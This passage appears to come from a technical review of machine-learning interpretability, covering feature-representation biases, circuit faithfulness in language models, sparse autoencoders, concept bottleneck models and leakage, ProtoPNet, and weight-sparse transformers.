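Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found a likely cause. They trained a network to answer two questions about 32 on-or-off inputs. The easy question was whether one input was on, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on, which is the parity rule again. The network learned to answer both perfectly on new test cases. When the researchers kept only the top two directions of its last hidden layer, it still answered the easy question perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four directions.

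The leading directions are the ones with the most variance. In *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one only about 5%. Suppose a network stores the easy answer as +3 or −3 and the hard answer as +1 or −1. If both answers are evenly split, their variances are 9 and 1. Keeping only the leading direction then preserves 90% of the variance but loses the hard answer completely. The network itself can still use the hard answer, because its next layer can give the smaller number a larger weight.

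This bias arises partly because networks learn easy features first, and features learned earlier tend to take up more variance. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard question first, the gap narrowed but did not close. A network can also compute a hard feature in several ways, which spreads the feature's signal over more directions. Rare features also took up less variance than common ones. But in some image networks, an object's shape took up more variance than its colour, even though the networks learned colour faster.

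Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the transformers may have used similarly weak features for unfamiliar strings, but this remains a hypothesis because they studied different networks and tasks. The choice of data is another possible cause, since directions calculated from strings up to ten levels deep may omit whatever the model uses to represent level 11. Adding deeper strings to the sample might fix this omission, but it wouldn't necessarily preserve a weak feature.

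### What this means for a safety review

Suppose a bank's reviewer studies a simplified copy that has lost one feature of the original network. The feature matters for one in 200 ordinary applicants, and the copy agrees with the original on half of those, so its fidelity on ordinary applicants is 99.75%. If a recession makes the feature matter for half of all applicants, fidelity falls to 75%. The reviewer can't predict this drop from the 99.75% score, even though a recession is when they most need to know what the network will do.

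Testing the copy on unusual inputs helps, but a copy that passes one such test can still fail another. One-position attention, for example, was faithful on new structures but failed on deeper nesting. For any input the reviewer can write down, running the original is more reliable than running the copy. The copy is most useful for reasoning about situations nobody has thought to test, but its fidelity there is unknown. Training a sparse network from the start would at least avoid the need to check a separate copy.

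Friedman and colleagues studied small models, mostly on artificial tasks, and simplified only one component at a time. They expected that simplifying several at once might increase the gap. Researchers have since looked for similar failures in larger language models.

### Circuits in larger language models

Many of these studies are about circuits, small parts of a network that are enough to produce a particular behaviour. To test a circuit, researchers replace the signals from the rest of the network, for instance with average values, and check whether the output changes.

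Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested circuits on variants of the tasks used to find them. They used GPT-2 small, an early model with 124 million parameters, and two models with seven and eight billion. In one task, a prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one box. A circuit from Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.93 when the question was about the first object listed, as in the prompts used to find it, and 0.27 when the question was about the eighth. A score of 1 matches the full model, and 0 is no better than removing the whole circuit. Across 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit worked on the other's prompts in only 43.

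Using a wider range of prompts to find a circuit can close such gaps. Rai and colleagues used a mix of addition prompts and box questions to find a single circuit, which scored about as well on each task as the circuit found for that task alone. But it mostly combined parts of the two separate circuits, so a reader could mistake two mechanisms for one.

Circuits can also fail to reproduce a model's mistakes on familiar prompts. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested circuits on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is Mary. Circuits found by hand or by algorithm matched GPT-2 small on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong. When they didn't match an error, they gave the correct name. GPT-2 small made only 225 errors on one set of 26,000 prompts, so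 a circuit could miss them all and still agree with the model 99% of the time. Restoring 63 omitted components to the hand-built circuit raised its match on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered its match on correct answers by only 0.41 points.

The evidence from larger models is less clear. On science questions, a circuit with 2% of the connections in Llama-3.1 8B matched 80.0% of the full model's correct answers and 54.9% of its errors. But when Zhang and colleagues considered only correct answers that were as close a call as the errors, the circuit matched 46.7%. The circuit therefore seems to do poorly on close calls in general, whether or not the full model answers correctly.

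Faithfulness scores can also mislead. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size. In 13.2–24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method, the circuit that reproduced the model's answers less well got the better score on a standard faithfulness measure. One reason is that replacing values in the rest of the network changes the circuit's inputs, so a circuit can score well because it suits the replacement values.

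### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, which supplied the features in XNNTab, may share the bias towards easy features. Lampinen and colleagues point out that training rewards sparse autoencoders for reproducing the parts of a network's internal vectors with the most variance. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

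Results on unfamiliar data are mixed. In *Line of Sight* (2025), a model for images and text did well on held-out data when an autoencoder's reconstructions replaced its vectors at one layer. But the same replacement at every position reduced its accuracy on multiple-choice questions to near chance, probably because the autoencoder had trained mainly on captions. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that autoencoder features were worse than simple linear classifiers at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested whether features from Gemma 2 could identify answerable questions in new domains. The features' performance ranged from almost random to better than that of linear classifiers.

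### Predicting behaviour from a model's internals

Two studies show that a model's internals can help predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers on bracket strings that fitted two rules equally well. A model could check whether the brackets were properly nested or only whether there were equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The rules give different results for strings such as `))((`, which never appeared in training. Attention patterns on familiar strings indicated which rule a model would follow on these new ones.

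However, some heads with these patterns worked against the rule they predicted, and disabling them made the model follow it more often. The effect of disabling attention on familiar strings also correlated only weakly (0.24) with its effect on new ones. Li and colleagues could make their predictions because they had hundreds of models to compare, which someone reviewing a single large language model would not have.

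Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, checked whether a single larger model, Llama-3-8B, still used mechanisms identified in earlier experiments when the prompts were altered. In the task about Mary and John, changing the language of the names cut the model's accuracy from 98% to 83%. The check separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the model's own confidence. It performed best of the methods tested in eight of ten such comparisons, though it had little advantage on exam questions, where researchers know less about the mechanism. The check requires running the model on each new prompt, so a reviewer can use it to flag a probable mistake when the prompt arrives but not to identify in advance which situations will cause one.

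## Image classifiers built on named concepts and prototypes

A network receives a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels as 268,203 numbers, none of which means anything alone. A simple model that weighs or tests these numbers one by one therefore gives no readable reason for calling the bird in the picture a goldfinch. Pixels also make it hard for experts to share what they know with a model. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) notes in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that a radiologist can tell a colleague that an X-ray shows a bone spur, but cannot easily tell a model the same thing by editing pixels.

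Interpretable design can still constrain the end of the network. The early layers stay as they are, but every prediction has to be based on concepts people can name, such as "black wings", or on comparisons with examples they can look at, such as patches of other photographs.

### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built image classifiers that work in two stages:

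$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

The network $g$ turns the image $x$ into a score for each concept on a fixed list, and $f$ turns the scores into a prediction. Koh and colleagues took a standard network, resized one layer so that it had one unit per concept, and trained each unit to match its concept. People must label the concepts in the training images, but not in new images.

The bird dataset has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The attribute labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird the attributes that most photographs of its species had. The knee dataset has 36,369 X-rays. The task is to grade osteoarthritis from 0 to 3, and the concepts are ten signs that radiologists had recorded, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint.

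In the bird model, $f$ is a single linear layer, so we can follow one bird through it by hand. Suppose the photograph shows an American goldfinch, and consider only three concepts and two species, with invented numbers. Glare hides part of the wings, so $g$ gives "black wings" a score of 0.2. It gives "yellow belly" 0.9 and "cone-shaped beak" 0.6. The species scores might then be

$$\text{goldfinch: } 2 \times 0.2 + 1 \times 0.9 + 2 \times 0.6 = 2.5$$

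$$\text{yellow warbler: } 3 \times 0.9 = 2.7$$

and the model answers "yellow warbler". A birder who reads the concept scores can see that the model missed the black wings. Changing that score to 1 raises the goldfinch's total to 4.1 and its probability from 45% to 80%.

The knee model is harder to read, because its $f$ is a small neural network with three layers.

### Training the two stages

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the model:

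- **Independent:** $g$ learns to predict the concepts from images, and $f$ learns to predict the label from the true concepts.
- **Sequential:** $g$ learns first, and $f$ then learns from the scores that $g$ produces, mistakes included.
- **Joint:** both learn together, minimizing the label error plus $\lambda$ times the concept error. A small $\lambda$ lets the model sacrifice accurate concepts for an accurate label.

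The table gives the root mean square error for knees and the share of wrong answers for birds.

| Model | Knee grade | Bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Ordinary network that also learns the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

Koh and colleagues call the bottleneck models comparable to the ordinary network. That is fair for the knee models, but the sequential bird model makes nearly 40% more mistakes than the ordinary network. The network in the last row is a better comparison because it also learned from the concept labels but did not have to base its predictions on the concepts. The best knee models are about level with it, and the joint bird model is 3.7 points behind.

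Missing concepts can't explain much of the gap on birds. Every bird of a species has the same recorded values for all 112 attributes, so a correct list would nearly always identify the species. But $g$ gets about 3% of the attributes wrong, or three or four per photograph, and $f$ has to choose among 200 species using that list.

On knees, the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. Koh and colleagues give a partial explanation for a simple case, in which the concepts are noisy linear functions of $d$ inputs and the label is a noisy linear function of $k$ concepts. Their result implies that, as the number of examples grows, the bottleneck reduces estimation error by at least the fraction

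$$\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right) \times \frac{v_{\text{label}}}{v_{\text{label}} + v_{\text{concepts}}}$$

where each $v$ is the variance of the noise in the label or in the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs and four times as much noise variance in the label as in the concepts, the reduction is at least 79%. The formula assumes that the inputs affect the label only through the concepts, so there is no approximation error to set against the gain.

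### Correcting a concept

To simulate an expert correcting the model, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with their recorded values at test time. On knees, correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On birds, accuracy also rose substantially, but only after they corrected several groups of attributes, chosen in random order. Independent models benefited most, because their $f$ had been trained on true concepts. A joint knee model with a small $\lambda$ became slightly less accurate after correction.

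This simulated expert never makes mistakes. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) tested fallible experts on drawings of two types of robot, which were defined by a rule the researchers wrote. An ordinary network classified 88% of the robots correctly. A bottleneck model that used the rule's seven concepts scored 84.5% without help and 92.0% after perfect corrections. When the expert was right about each concept 80% of the time, the model scored 88.6% if the expert corrected at most one concept per robot and 86.0% if the expert corrected all seven.

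Corrections also can't supply a concept that the list lacks. When the list included only the foot shapes in the model's training images, perfect corrections raised its accuracy to 85.7%, still below the ordinary network's. Four in ten test robots had other kinds of feet, which weren't on the list.

Skirzyński and colleagues also found a task where the bottleneck helped greatly without any corrections. The models had to check completed Sudoku boards and could pass a board to a person if they were unsure. The concepts were the 27 rows, columns and blocks, each either valid or not. When the target was 99% accuracy on the boards a model kept, a bottleneck model handled about 80% of boards and an ordinary network under 3%. The concepts break this task into easy parts, and the rule that combines them is simply that all 27 must be valid.

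### Leakage

A concept score is a number between 0 and 1, so it can carry more information than a yes or no. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of a classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so a yes or no for each concept can't distinguish them. But $g$ might give cats 0.92 for fur and 0.90 for tail, and dogs the reverse. The scores correctly indicate that both animals have fur and a tail, but $f$ can still tell them apart by checking which score is higher. The model stays accurate by using information that the concept names do not describe, which researchers call leakage.

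*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) showed this by training knee models with a single concept each. Predicting the grade from the true value of one concept gave an error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models with one concept had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 they reached with all ten. A score labelled "bone spurs" must therefore have carried much information about the grade that bone spurs alone do not provide.

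Joint training encourages this because it adjusts $g$ to improve $f$'s predictions. However, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage even when $g$ learned the concepts before anyone specified the final task. The concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the task was to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. The images contained no 4s or 5s, so the true concept labels could not help and accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. A concept score reflects how far an image is from the boundary between yes and no, so a 9 might score higher on "is a 4" than a 0 does, and $f$ can use the difference.

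In another of their experiments, the label was yes if at least two of three independent concepts were true, but the model had units for only two of them. The true values of those two determine the label only when they agree, so predicting from them alone gives an AUC of 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, so its scores for those two concepts must also have encoded information about the third.

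Leakage matters most when somebody acts on the concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts, so the model may store signs of spread in its value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then unknowingly erases that information.

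### Measuring leakage

Ordinary test scores do not reveal leakage, since both the concepts and the label can be right. Parisini and colleagues measure it with mutual information, $I$, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For concept $i$, with true value $c_i$ and score $\hat{c}_i$, the leakage about the label $y$ is

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

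where $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the label. If the label is an even yes-or-no split, its uncertainty is one bit. A concept that truly provides 0.2 bits about it, but whose score provides 0.7, has a leakage of 0.5.

Two of their models, trained on computer-generated shapes, each got 100% of the concepts and labels right. When the researchers replaced every concept score with its true value, one model did as well as a final stage trained on true concepts, but the other fell 67 points short. The leakage measure, averaged over concepts, correlated with this shortfall on all eight datasets tested, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.84. A larger $\lambda$ reduced leakage but never to zero, and a very large $\lambda$ made the label harder to learn.

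Automatic labelling can make the problem severe. In the robot task, Skirzyński and colleagues used CLIP, a model that matches images to text, instead of people to label the concepts. Correcting all the concepts lowered the bottleneck model's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. Accuracy fell by a similar amount when they rounded the model's concept scores to yes or no, which didn't change its answer on any concept. The model's predictions had depended on the exact scores, which any correction replaced.

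### Repairs and what they cost

The obvious way to prevent leakage is to pass only yes-or-no answers to $f$. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), this lowered accuracy to near 50% on data where the concepts were unrelated to the label, as it should. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that this doesn't fully prevent leakage, because enough yes-or-no answers can encode a lot about an image even if the questions are random. They also found that leakage persisted when they added unnamed units to absorb the extra information, and when they forced the concept scores to be uncorrelated.

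Havasi and colleagues measured how much accuracy models lose on the bird photographs when their concepts are limited to yes or no. They also tested an autoregressive version, which predicts the concepts one at a time, using its earlier answers. It can learn, for example, that an animal with scales won't have fur.

| Model | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Joint, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.1% | 82.1% |
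| Joint, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Yes-or-no concepts | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Yes-or-no, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The model with the simple repair scores 3.2 points lower than the best leaky model, and the one with the autoregressive repair scores 1 point lower. The model in the first row uses the same $\lambda$ as Koh and colleagues' joint bird model. It identifies the right species four times in five but almost never gets every attribute right.

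Repairing the leak has somewhat greater drawbacks than the table shows. The leaky models used a linear $f$, while the repaired ones used a network with a hidden layer of 200 units, which is more flexible and harder to interpret. The autoregressive model also took about five times as long to train.

When important concepts are missing from the list, yes-or-no answers reduce accuracy far more. Havasi and colleagues add a side channel, a set of unnamed units that feed into $f$ alongside the concepts. This restored the lost accuracy, and corrections to the named concepts still worked. The explanation becomes partial, but users know that it is, and the researchers estimate what share of the relevant information the named concepts supply.

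Concept embedding models represent each concept by a long list of numbers. They are often as accurate as ordinary networks. But Parisini and colleagues found that they leak information, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that they may be less interpretable than the original design.

Espinosa Zarlenga, who helped develop concept embedding models, argues that some leakage is worth having. With only 22 of the bird concepts, a model without leakage identified the right species 47.6% of the time. A model with 500 extra unnamed units was right 73.3% of the time, and its concept scores were about as accurate. It also responded well to corrections, because its training penalized label errors made after all the concepts had been set to their true values. On average, 4.3 of the five units with the largest weights for each species were the same in both models.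 Without the penalty, only 2.0 were.

Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that nobody has a good reason to prefer the less accurate model, since 22 concepts can only partly explain either one. This is persuasive for a birder who wants to give the model hints, but less so for someone who wants to know why the model gave its answer. The model without leakage computes its answer from the 22 concept scores, so the scores fully explain the answer even when it is wrong. The other model's 26-point lead in accuracy comes from unnamed units. Parisini and colleagues add that a bad response to corrections proves leakage, but a good response does not rule it out.

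### ProtoPNet: comparing patches

Concept labels are expensive, and some visual cues have no name. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), which needs only the species labels. It explains each classification by showing which part of the new photograph resembles which part of a training photograph.

An ordinary image network, called the base network, first turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each described by a vector of at least 128 numbers. ProtoPNet also stores ten prototypes for each of the 200 species, and each prototype is a vector of the same length. If $d$ is the distance between a prototype and the closest of the 49 cells, their similarity is

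$$\log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the score finite. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, a squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of 0.7, a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6, and a perfect match gives 9.2. The score for a species is a weighted sum of the similarities.

In Chen and colleagues' main example, the photograph is of a red-bellied woodpecker. Its head matches a prototype head of that species with a similarity of 6.499, and its wing matches a prototype wing with a similarity of 4.392. If both weights were 1, these matches would add 10.891 points to the score for "red-bellied woodpecker". The network does the same for the other prototypes and species, and "red-bellied woodpecker" gets the highest score.

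Training has three stages. The network first learns vectors that place each photograph close to a prototype of its own species and far from those of other species. The algorithm then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so that users can see it. Finally, it adjusts the weights, pushing those that connect each prototype to other species towards zero. This discourages reasoning such as "it is a sparrow because it doesn't look like a gull".

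Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six base networks and compared each version with the base network alone, using photographs cropped to the bird.

| Base network | Alone | With ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% |

ProtoPNet raised the accuracy of the two weakest networks and lowered that of the others by 0.3 to 3.5 points. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best opaque models of the time on cropped photographs. However, combining three ordinary networks would probably have raised their accuracy too, and anyone interpreting the combined model has 30 prototypes per species to examine.

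### Whether matching patches look alike

The explanation "this looks like that" works only if the patches look alike to a person. The network compares vectors, and patches that look different to a person can have similar vectors. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) tested this in two ways. Imperceptible changes to a photograph made ProtoPNet match its prototypes to arbitrary regions of the image. JPEG compression, which hardly changes a photograph's appearance, could sharply reduce the similarity ProtoPNet computed between a patch and its compressed copy.

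The picture of a patch is also only approximate. *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) describes how ProtoPNet stretches its 7-by-7 similarity map to the size of the photograph and crops it to the highest 5% of values. But each cell of the map depends on a wider area of the photograph than its own square, so the cause of a match may lie outside the crop.

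In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022), 15 people looked at prototype patches for everyday categories and guessed the right category 98% of the time, but rated only 27% of the prototypes as completely useful for identifying it.

Some researchers have kept the design and tried to improve the explanation. *This Looks Like That, Because ...* (2020) adds a measure of how much hue, texture, contrast and other visual characteristics contributed to each match, which can show that two heads matched because of their colour and not their shape. *This Looks Like Those* (2023) introduces ProtoConcepts, which shows several patches for each prototype so that viewers can see what the patches have in common. In its user study, people who saw these explanations answered 62.1% of questions correctly, compared with 51.5% for people who saw ProtoPNet's,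 a result not distinguishable from guessing.

Newer designs have not always produced better matches. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) reports 1,156 comparisons in which people judged which method's prototypes looked more like the patches they matched. ProtoPNet won 64% of its comparisons, second only to TesNet, a later method. Work on the design has continued, including ProtoPNeXt, the subject of *This Looks Better than That* (2024).

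### The layers that find the concepts

Concept bottlenecks and ProtoPNet make the last steps of a network readable, but the layers that detect a concept or describe a patch are as opaque as in any other image network. Margeloiu and colleagues examined the concept detectors with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a score. Even in models with independent training, the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg.

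Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge that saliency maps are not fully reliable, but the labels may explain why a detector would behave this way. Every bird of a species is labeled with the same wing pattern, so a detector that recognizes the species from its head can predict the wing pattern correctly without using the wing.

Named concepts let a user partly make up for this opacity. A birder can see whether a bird has black wings without knowing how the network detected them. A similarity score of 6.499 is harder to check because it measures a distance between vectors that mean nothing to the birder.

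Checking concepts one photograph at a time does not show when the detectors will fail. To test for such failures, Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background, such as forest paths, for training, then switched the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 62.7% of the test photographs, and the joint bottleneck model in 48.2%. The bottleneck helped because many species share a concept such as black wings, so the detectors were trained on it against many backgrounds. But they still got about 7% of the concepts wrong, compared with 3% on the original photographs, probably because they also relied on the background.

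## Language models built to be interpretable

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the inside of a language model readable, not only its last steps. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), they trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each part connects to only a few others.

### Why ordinary transformers are hard to read

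An ordinary transformer is dense, meaning that almost none of its weights are zero. Its neurons often have several unrelated uses, so knowing that one is active reveals little about what the model is doing. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by having concepts share neurons. With two neurons and three concepts, for example, a network could store A as (1, 0), B as (−0.5, 0.87) and C as (−0.5, −0.87). If only one concept occurs at a time, the next layer can distinguish the three by combining the values of both neurons. But the first neuron's value changes with all three concepts, so it can't be labeled with just one.

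In the review *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (November 2026) describe an earlier remedy for neurons that mix concepts, an activation function that lets strongly active neurons suppress the others in their layer. More neurons then had one clear meaning, but the suppressed neurons still carried mixtures of concepts in their small remaining values, which a later rescaling step amplified again. The remedy had only moved the mixing, which is a reason to constrain the whole network at once.

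### Training with few weights

Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code. After every training step, their algorithm keeps the largest weights in each matrix by absolute value and sets the rest to zero. For example, if it keeps half of the weights 0.9, −0.6, 0.2 and 0.05, they become 0.9, −0.6, 0 and 0. A zeroed weight can return only if a single update makes it larger in absolute value than one of the weights that were kept. Training starts with a dense model and gradually reduces the number of nonzero weights allowed, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

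This makes superposition harder, because a network that spreads a concept over ten neurons needs connections to all ten, and it has few connections available.

### Finding a circuit and testing it

To test whether the models were easier to interpret, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, the correct choice depends on whether a variable holds a set or a string.

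They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task. They gave every node (a neuron, or a single channel that a layer reads or writes) a switch that, when off, froze the node at its average value over the training data. An optimizer adjusted the switches to keep both the error on the task and the number of active nodes low. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They measured the circuit's size by counting the non-zero weights between the remaining nodes.

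The researchers tested the circuit by freezing parts of the model to remove their contribution. The circuit could still do the task when they froze everything outside it. When they froze only the circuit, performance collapsed, so the rest of the model had no adequate substitute for it.

In sparse models, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in dense models with a similar loss on the training task.

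### How one circuit closes a string

The circuit that matches quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. For example, if the code so far is `print("hello`, tokenized as `print`, `("` and `hello`, the model must predict whether `")` or `')` comes next.

1. In the first layer, two neurons respond to the token `("`. One is positive for either kind of quotation mark and so detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
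2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key. The last token always produces the same positive query, so the head attends mostly to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal from there to the last token. A positive value makes `")` more likely, and a negative value makes `')` more likely.

In an example with invented numbers, the query times the key is 6 at the opening mark and 0 at the other two tokens, so the mark receives $e^6/(e^6+2)$, or 99.5%, of the attention. If the copied signal is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single mark, the head outputs about +0.995 or −0.995, respectively.

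The main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, 9 of which matter for the behaviour studied here, so these components take part in other behaviour too. Only some of the nodes kept exactly the same meaning across all the training text.

### Using a circuit to predict mistakes

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and compares the result with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.15, a flat list of ten tokens falls below it, with one open bracket and an average of 0.1, while a nested list of the same length exceeds it, with two open brackets and an average of 0.2. But a nested list of 40 tokens averages only 0.05, so the model should misclassify it as flat.

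The sparse model failed as predicted, and so did dense models of similar capability. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list also fooled the sparse model, as its circuit implied. These results are better evidence of understanding than the removal tests, because the researchers predicted failures on unusual inputs, where Friedman and colleagues' simplified copies had been misleading.

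The evidence comes from only three circuits, though, which Gao and colleagues chose because they looked simple and interpreted by hand, spending about a day on each. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes. The researchers also had to manually remove redundant parts of the bracket circuit. Freezing nodes at their average is a fairly lenient test, and the circuits did much worse on a stricter one that gives supposedly irrelevant nodes random values from the training data.

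### The capability-interpretability frontier

At a fixed total size, models with fewer non-zero weights had smaller circuits but predicted code less well. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights had smaller circuits and predicted code better. It has more possible positions for those weights, and their positions also store information. Each neuron also has fewer connections. Training on more data improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

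The trade-off therefore follows a curve for models of a given size, and increasing the size shifts the whole curve, but this takes a lot of computing. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, in training and in use, as a dense model of the same capability. Graphics chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's scattered zeros break up those blocks. An Nvidia H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. Better software could recover part of the difference, but Gao and colleagues think sparse networks of this kind can never be as efficient as dense ones.

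They also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A year later, Barez and colleagues gave the same limit and listed unstable training and poor scalability as the method's main weaknesses. They think larger and sparser models may eventually be both readable and capable. They also describe a less demanding constraint that makes only the attention patterns sparse. Researchers can add it to an existing language model through further training, and performance stays close to the original, but the rest of the model remains dense.

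### Bridges to existing models

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges that connect the two models before each attention or neuron layer. One half of each bridge converts the dense model's internal values into the sparse model's, and the other half does the reverse. The training objective rewards hybrids, with early layers from one model and later layers from the other, that still make the dense model's predictions.

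They tested this on four-layer models. In the sparse model, they found a channel that recorded the type of quotation mark. They gave the dense model a string that opened with a double mark, calculated how the sparse channel would change if the mark were single, and carried that change across the bridge. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. A similar edit to a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon also worked, but the effect was weaker.

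These are two hand-picked channels, and the results show only that the dense model stores something similar where the bridge can reach it. A bridged sparse model is still a replacement for the original, so anyone relying on it would have to test it on unfamiliar inputs.

### Explaining single weights

A circuit explains what a few weights do in one task, but the same weights may do something else on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short rule could describe when a single weight matters across all of a model's usual text.

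The researchers set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read those passages and wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short programs, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To score a rule, the researchers kept the weight only where the rule applied, then only where it did not. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If keeping it only where the rule applies gives a loss of 2.001, the rule accounts for 90% of the effect. If keeping it only in the other places gives a loss of 2.009, those places account for 10%. A rule passed if it accounted for at least 75% of the effect, the other places accounted for at most 25%, and it applied to no more than half of the text.

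The controls were Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model, and a dense model with the same architecture as one of the sparse models. The table gives the share of non-zero weights that passed. The strictest test, in the last column, required a reliably high average over ten new samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model of Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
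| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The controls matter because a language model given 100 attempts found a plausible rule for about one dense weight in eight, but almost none of those rules survived repeated testing. A much larger share of the rules found for sparse models survived. The sparse models' advantage also held when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with similar effects on the loss, so it is not due only to each sparse weight having a larger effect.

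In the code model, one neuron responded to numbers. Each of its nine input weights had its own rule, and several of these rules picked out numbers with one, two or three digits. A label for the whole neuron would not have shown these differences between the weights.

Even so, 85% of the non-zero weights in the best model failed the strictest test. Some of these weights may have a clear role that the rules couldn't express, since nearly all of the rules concerned one token and its immediate neighbours, which is too narrow for a condition such as "inside an open string". The passing rates also changed by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the order of the four models stayed the same. A rule that predicts when a weight matters also does not explain what the weight computes.

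### A layer of named concepts

Another approach takes fewer resources: it leaves most of the transformer dense and adds a concept bottleneck. *Concept Layers* (2025) inserts named concepts into an existing language model, where users can change them. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) learns its concepts at several layers instead of taking them from a list. It also describes concept bottleneck language models by Sun and colleagues (2025) that support both classification and control of larger models. No list of concepts covers everything people write about, and *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that whatever the list omits may be lost.

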